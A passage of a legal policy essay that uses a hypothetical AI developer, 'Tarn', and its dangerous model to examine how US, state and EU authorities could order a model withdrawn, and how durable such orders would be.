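Critics of cross-border orders think no country should decide what people elsewhere may read or use. In 2024 Australia's online safety regulator wanted X to hide footage of a stabbing in a Sydney church from users worldwide, but the Federal Court refused to extend a temporary order requiring this. FIRE's *Episode IV*, which recounts the case, warns that if every country could impose its speech rules on a global platform, the strictest rules might apply to everyone. The same could happen with AI models, because if Tarn had to obey a worldwide order from London, it would be hard to explain why it could ignore one from Beijing.

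Two bills in the US Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove foreign regulators' immunity and let Americans sue them over "censorship" orders, according to Byrne's account in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). If the bills passed, a British AI regulator that ordered Tarn to block certain answers might have to defend itself in an American court.

The objection has little force against an order that applies only within the regulator's own territory. Byrne himself accepts that Britain has a sovereign right to block websites at home. The objection is stronger against worldwide orders, but sovereignty also protects the country that would suffer the harm. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes that crossed the border and damaged farms in Washington state. Britain has an interest in what Tarn-3 does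 abroad if that could cause an epidemic in Britain.

Governments also disagree less about biological weapons than about speech. Nearly all of them have joined the treaty that bans such weapons, so a narrow agreement on models that help people make them would not require countries to accept one another's views on pornography or politics. The agreement would need to define these models strictly, because an authoritarian government could describe almost any unwelcome information as a threat to public safety.

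Each country could reasonably be allowed to exclude a dangerous model from its own market, while only the developer's home country could order a worldwide stop. Governments could agree that when one regulator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, the home regulator must examine the evidence and give a reasoned answer within, say, 48 hours. The British body would send its transcripts to Washington on Friday, and by Sunday the Secretary of Commerce would either order Tarn to stop or explain the refusal. The only government that can readily enforce the decision would still make it, but Britain would have no good remedy if the Secretary was wrong.

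## How long the authority behind an order lasts

A government that orders Tarn to switch off Tarn-3 may later change its mind or lose an election. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it, so Tarn might only have to wait for a friendlier Secretary. It could also hope that somebody would abolish the power. How hard that would be depends on where the power comes from. The table lists these sources from easiest to hardest to undo.

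| Source of authority | Who can end it | How fast | How it can fail while still in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The President | In a day | Companies decline to cooperate |
| Order under an older statute | The department that issued it, or a court | In a day, if the department changes its mind | A judge decides that the statute does not cover AI models |
| Dedicated statute | Congress, normally with the President's signature | Months or years | Officials do not use it, or lack the staff to |
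| Court judgment | The court, usually when a party asks | Weeks to years | Nobody asks the judge to punish disobedience |

The last two rows differ less than they appear to. A judgment survives a change of government, but a judge will usually lift an injunction if Congress repeals the law it is based on.

### Executive orders

An executive order announces policy and instructs federal officials, as Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*. The President needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to oblige a private company to act. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over the country's steel mills, and the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he had no such authority.

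President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, therefore relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President influence industry for national defence. According to LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, the order told the Commerce Department to collect information from developers about the training, security and safety test results of their most capable models. By the end of January 2024, the department was demanding these reports. But the order apparently relied on a part of the Act that only lets the government gather information. Officials might have learned of Tarn-3's weakness this way without being able to do anything about it.

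President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, without needing a vote or a hearing. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the reports routine but had not finalized it. A final regulation would probably have lasted a little longer, because an agency normally has to invite comments and give reasons before it repeals one.

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department, and in 2024 the Institute agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. No statute had created it, so in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was able to rename it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and change its priorities. The Center still tests models for cyber and biological risks, but its new tasks include resisting foreign regulation of American companies. A later Secretary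 could close it just as easily. The voluntary review scheme of June 2026 also comes from an executive order, so the next President could quickly end it.

### The June 2026 directive

The Commerce Department used an older statute much more forcefully on 12 June, issuing a directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign person could access either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the danger.

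Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence for an item that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The department regularly sends such letters to chip sellers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes, but it had never sent one that covered every foreigner in the world.

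Anthropic called the weakness minor, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports a more serious account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The restrictions lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

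Anthropic did not sue over the directive, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, which had employees in Canada, told the federal court in Washington that Fable 5 was integral to its platform and that the directive went beyond the export statute (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). It filed the case on 23 June and dropped it once access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). No judge decided whether the department had the power to issue the directive, so a later Secretary could send Tarn a similar letter.

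Legion would have had a good argument that remote access to a model is not an export. The main objection in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is that a customer who sends a prompt receives only an answer, and never sees the model's weights or source code. The export rules cover the "release" of technology to foreigners, and the department has said that potential access is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of software as outside the rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it, but judges tend to give such later bills little weight.

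Rozenshtein considers the directive's legal basis plausible. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a cyber weapon might be a controlled export. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

Legion also faced a procedural obstacle, because the 2018 Act exempts the department's export decisions from the usual law for challenging agency decisions. A company must instead show that officials acted wholly outside their powers or violated the Constitution. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared the first kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass" because it rarely succeeds. A statute written for another purpose can therefore give a developer less protection in court than the FRONTIER Act would.

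The department could apply a better rule to Tarn-3 than the one on military intelligence. LawAI describes separate controls on exports that the seller knows will help someone make biological weapons. But the department would still have to show that answering a prompt is an export. Export law also does not cover American citizens and permanent residents. If Tarn could sort its users by nationality, which Anthropic could not do, it could keep selling Tarn-3 to an American amateur in Ohio.

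### How far an old statute can stretch

Courts have become less willing to let agencies find new powers in old laws. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) concerned a Commerce Department rule that made herring boats pay for the government observers they carried. For forty years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

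An agency's view can still persuade a judge, especially if the agency has held it consistently. The Commerce Department's older opinions on remote access would therefore count against its new position. But *Loper Bright* recognises that Congress can give an agency discretion. A judge would probably defer to the Secretary on whether Tarn-3 is essential to national security, but not on whether a conversation with it is an export.

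The major questions doctrine is a further limit. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political significance. The Environmental Protection Agency therefore could not rely on a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act to move the country's electricity production away from coal.

In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court applied similar reasoning to the President. A 1977 emergency-powers law let the President "regulate" imports during a national emergency, and President Trump had used it to impose tariffs on goods from most of the world. The Court ruled six to three in February that the law did not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, but only two other justices joined him on that point. The three liberal justices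 thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

An 18-day restriction on two models might not raise a major question, even though Anthropic said Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people. A permanent licensing system for frontier models, assembled from private letters, almost certainly would. The department may be able to use export law in one emergency, but export law would be an unwise basis for an oversight body.

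### Who controls a dedicated statute

The FRONTIER Act would remove most of these doubts by giving the Secretary an express power to suspend a model. A judge would still decide what "imminent" means, but the government would not have to argue that a chat is an export. The bill would be hard to pass because legislation usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and it would be hard to repeal for the same reason.

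The President could still control how officials used the power. Section 8 gives it to the Secretary, whom the President can dismiss at any time. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security, without a Senate vote. An official who can appoint a subordinate can normally dismiss that person. An Under Secretary who kept pressing for an order against Tarn, or refused to weaken the rules on safety frameworks, could quickly lose the job.

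Congress used to be able to create a commission whose members the President could remove only for misconduct or neglect. The FTC had worked this way since 1914, and the Supreme Court approved the arrangement in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without claiming she had done anything wrong. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court sided with him six to three and overruled the 1935 decision.

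The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one President, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that this power includes making binding rules, deciding cases inside an agency and suing in the government's name. Ordering Tarn to withdraw a model would surely count too. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the majority was relying on disputed historical evidence to discard more than a century of practice.

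On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which an AI oversight body created in 2027 would not have. The Court left open whether Congress can still protect officials below the heads of agencies, so a statute might protect the chief tester, who would only report findings, but not the person who signs the orders.

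Congress can still shape how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring Senate approval of appointees, a minimum number of members present, or more than a bare majority for each decision. These rules restrain a President who wants the agency to act, but they can help one who wants it to do nothing. After President Trump removed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the Board spent most of the year without the three members it needs to decide cases. An AI commission with too few members to make decisions could not have suspended Tarn-3.

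Funding is a less visible means of control. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps run the voluntary tests of frontier models, had lost a third of its staff by June 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The White House also wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. Without biologists on staff, an oversight body would probably never have discovered what Tarn-3 could do, even if it had every legal power.

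Separate funding helps an agency only if its head requests the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025, the bureau's acting director told the Federal Reserve that it needed no money for the next quarter.

### When nobody sues

Enforcement of even a properly issued order depends on the Attorney General, who "may" sue a developer that ignores it. Courts rarely question a decision not to enforce a law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Food and Drug Administration had refused death row prisoners' request to act against the unapproved use of drugs for executions. The Supreme Court held that judges should normally leave such refusals alone because an agency has to decide how to spend limited resources.

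In 2024 Congress passed a law, with support from both parties, that banned American companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it by 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously two days before the deadline. On his first day in office, President Trump told the Attorney General not to enforce it for 75 days, and he extended the delay repeatedly over the following year while his officials arranged a deal. During that year the law had almost no effect on the app's users.

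States cannot easily fill the gap when the federal government stops enforcing a rule. More than a dozen states sued when the Trump administration stopped enforcing restrictions on forced reset triggers, which let rifles fire almost like machine guns. Bloomberg Law's *States Drop Suit Over DOJ Reversal on Forced Reset Gun Triggers* (2026) reports that they dropped the case in April 2026. The government had kept a promise not to return seized triggers to those states, but it did not resume enforcement.

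Tarn would still take a risk by relying on a friendly Attorney General. The government generally has five years to sue for a civil penalty, which is longer than a presidential term. If Tarn ignored a final order for 90 days, a later Attorney General could seek up to $10 million per day, or $900 million in total, which equals 225 days of Tarn's revenue. A cautious company would ask for a formal settlement, which would bind the next administration, and its executives might ask for pardons.

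### One federal route, and the states

The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would make section 8 the only federal route for restricting a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. No older law could authorize such a restriction unless it expressly mentioned section 8. *Youngstown* suggests that courts would enforce the clause even against the President, whose power is weakest where Congress has forbidden the action.

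If the bill had been law in June 2026, Anthropic could have argued that the export directive was void. The department might have replied that it was worried about foreign spies, not a catastrophe. The clause covers action taken even "in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a mixed motive would not have saved the directive. But Anthropic would have had to prove what officials were thinking from a letter that gave little explanation. The clause also has an odd gap, because officials could still use other laws against a danger they called serious but not imminent.

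Having only one route also means that if the Secretary refuses to act, there is no other federal recourse. State law then becomes more important as a backstop, but the bill would limit that too. Section 9 would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

Those areas do not obviously include an order to stop a model. Section 8's exclusivity clause binds only federal officials, so California could argue that it can still give its Attorney General the power to suspend models. Tarn would answer that a state shutdown would undermine the careful limits in section 8, and a court might well agree. Laws that do not single out AI developers, including public nuisance law, would survive, so New York or Illinois might still be able to bring a slow public nuisance lawsuit. It is also unclear whether California's existing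 duties count as "new", which will cause disputes.

ARI objects that section 9 has no expiry date and would take effect at once, while the federal market for private assessors would take years to develop. Even a simpler duty, publishing a federal safety framework, would not apply to large developers until 1 March 2028 if the bill became law on 1 March 2027.

In reply, industry makes a fair case for a single authority. Broadband Breakfast cites a count by the trade group CCIA of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. A developer serves much the same model to the whole country, so the strictest state may in effect decide for everyone. That case is even stronger for an order to stop, because if California made Tarn shut down its servers there, customers in Texas could lose the model too.

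Attempts to override state AI laws have so far rested on weak authority. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, but, as Bullock notes, a President generally cannot override a state law by decree. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement arguing that federal law already displaces state laws such as Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's reply that the FTC has no power to displace state laws.

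Pressure has done more than court rulings to weaken or block state AI laws. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and the AI company xAI. Utah's frontier AI bill passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

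Trahan's November outline would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. This is the better rule when a President can leave the federal power unused, though judges will sometimes struggle to decide whether a state law is more protective. A state that required incident reports within 24 hours instead of 72 would clearly be more protective, but one that required audits twice as often and half as thorough might not be.

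### The Commission as its own enforcer

No single politician can revoke the EU's AI Act. An amendment needs a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and a large majority of member governments. The EU still changed the Act in about eight months. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before strict duties on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin. The amendments postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. They did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, but lawmakers could use the same procedure to weaken those powers.

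The Commission is better protected from national politics than an American Secretary. Its members serve five-year terms and may not take instructions from any government, and Parliament can dismiss them only as a group, by a two-thirds vote. The AI Office has no comparable protection from the Commission. EU law requires data protection authorities to be completely independent, but the AI Office officials who investigate Tarn would work for the Commission, which also negotiates trade with Washington.

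The Commission can also choose not to act. Companies that build products on Tarn-3 can complain to the AI Office that Tarn has broken the Act, but they cannot make the Commission fine Tarn. However, the Commission does not need a separate prosecutor to bring a case, so one hostile official elsewhere in government cannot quietly make its decisions unenforceable by declining to prosecute.

### How long a judgment lasts

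A new Attorney General who wants to end an injunction has to ask a court, because announcing a change of policy does not cancel it. In the late 1940s, for example, the Justice Department won court orders that restricted how the big Hollywood studios could deal with cinemas. When the department decided in 2019 that the orders were out of date, it had to apply to a court in New York, which considered objections and ended the orders in August 2020, after about seventy years.

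Under Rule 60 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can change or end an injunction if it would no longer be fair to keep applying it. The Supreme Court explained in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992) that the party asking must show a significant change in the facts or the law, and that the new terms must suit that change. Tarn could show such a change by proving that its new safeguards reliably blocked the weapons help, but not merely by arguing again that the testers had been wrong.

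An injunction can become unenforceable if Congress changes the law behind it. In the 1850s the Supreme Court ruled that a bridge over the Ohio River at Wheeling unlawfully obstructed steamboats. Congress then declared the bridge lawful, and in 1856 the Court accepted that its order could no longer be enforced. Past penalties are more secure because, under *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), Congress cannot tell courts to reopen a final judgment. It could still forgive a debt that Tarn owed to the government.

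An injunction under section 8 would probably be short-lived, because there would be nothing left to enforce once the emergency order lapsed. Tarn and the government could agree to a longer-lasting consent decree, in which Tarn would promise to keep certain safeguards for perhaps ten years and the judge would make that promise a court order. A later President could not release Tarn from it without the judge's approval.

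Somebody would still have to enforce the decree. If the government lost interest, a judge could appoint a private lawyer to prosecute Tarn for criminal contempt, but the President could pardon the offence. In 2017 President Trump pardoned Joe Arpaio, an Arizona sheriff who had defied a judge's order on immigration patrols. A court normally imposes civil contempt fines only if the winning side asks for them. A private certifier that had turned an arbitration award into a judgment would be in a stronger position, because it could keep enforcing the judgment whoever was President.

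### Insulation and democratic control

Those who want to protect an oversight body from politics can argue that elected officials face more pressure against an order than for it. If the Secretary stops Tarn-3, Tarn loses $4 million a day and its customers complain at once, but nobody sees an attack that the order prevented. Companies can also reach a President in ways that future victims can't. The Brennan Center notes that some AI developers made large donations to Trump or to projects linked to him while lobbying for exemptions. The danger doesn't change with elections, and a developer that expects the rules to disappear in two years has little reason to invest in following them.

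The democratic objection is that technical experts have no special authority to decide how much risk to accept. A biologist can estimate how much Tarn-3 helps an amateur, but is no better placed than others to decide whether that risk outweighs the model's value to hospitals and drug companies. Insulation also protects bad decisions. If a body that nobody could dismiss suspended a safe model used by hundreds of millions of people, voters would have no way to remove those responsible. In remarks published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances 7 Bills, 6 Nominations*, Senator Ted Cruz warned in general terms against handing Congress's work to "seemingly neutral administrators". His warning supports writing detailed statutes more than it supports giving a President broad discretion.

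Both sides are partly right, because testers should be able to report their findings without fear of dismissal, and someone answerable to voters should decide whether to stop the model. *Slaughter* leaves room for this division, because the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must tell Congress within three days about an order to stop a model, but need not tell anyone about a decision not to issue one. Congress could require the testers to send any finding of imminent risk to the Secretary and the four congressional committees at the same time, with the dangerous details in a classified annex. The Secretary would then have a few days to issue an order or give written reasons for refusing.

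Congress could also let state attorneys general sue to enforce an emergency order, as the bill already does for its disclosure and auditing rules. They could not issue orders themselves, so the Secretary would still decide whether to stop Tarn-3. But a President who wanted to free Tarn from an order would have to get it rescinded, in a published decision with reasons, rather than simply leave it unenforced.
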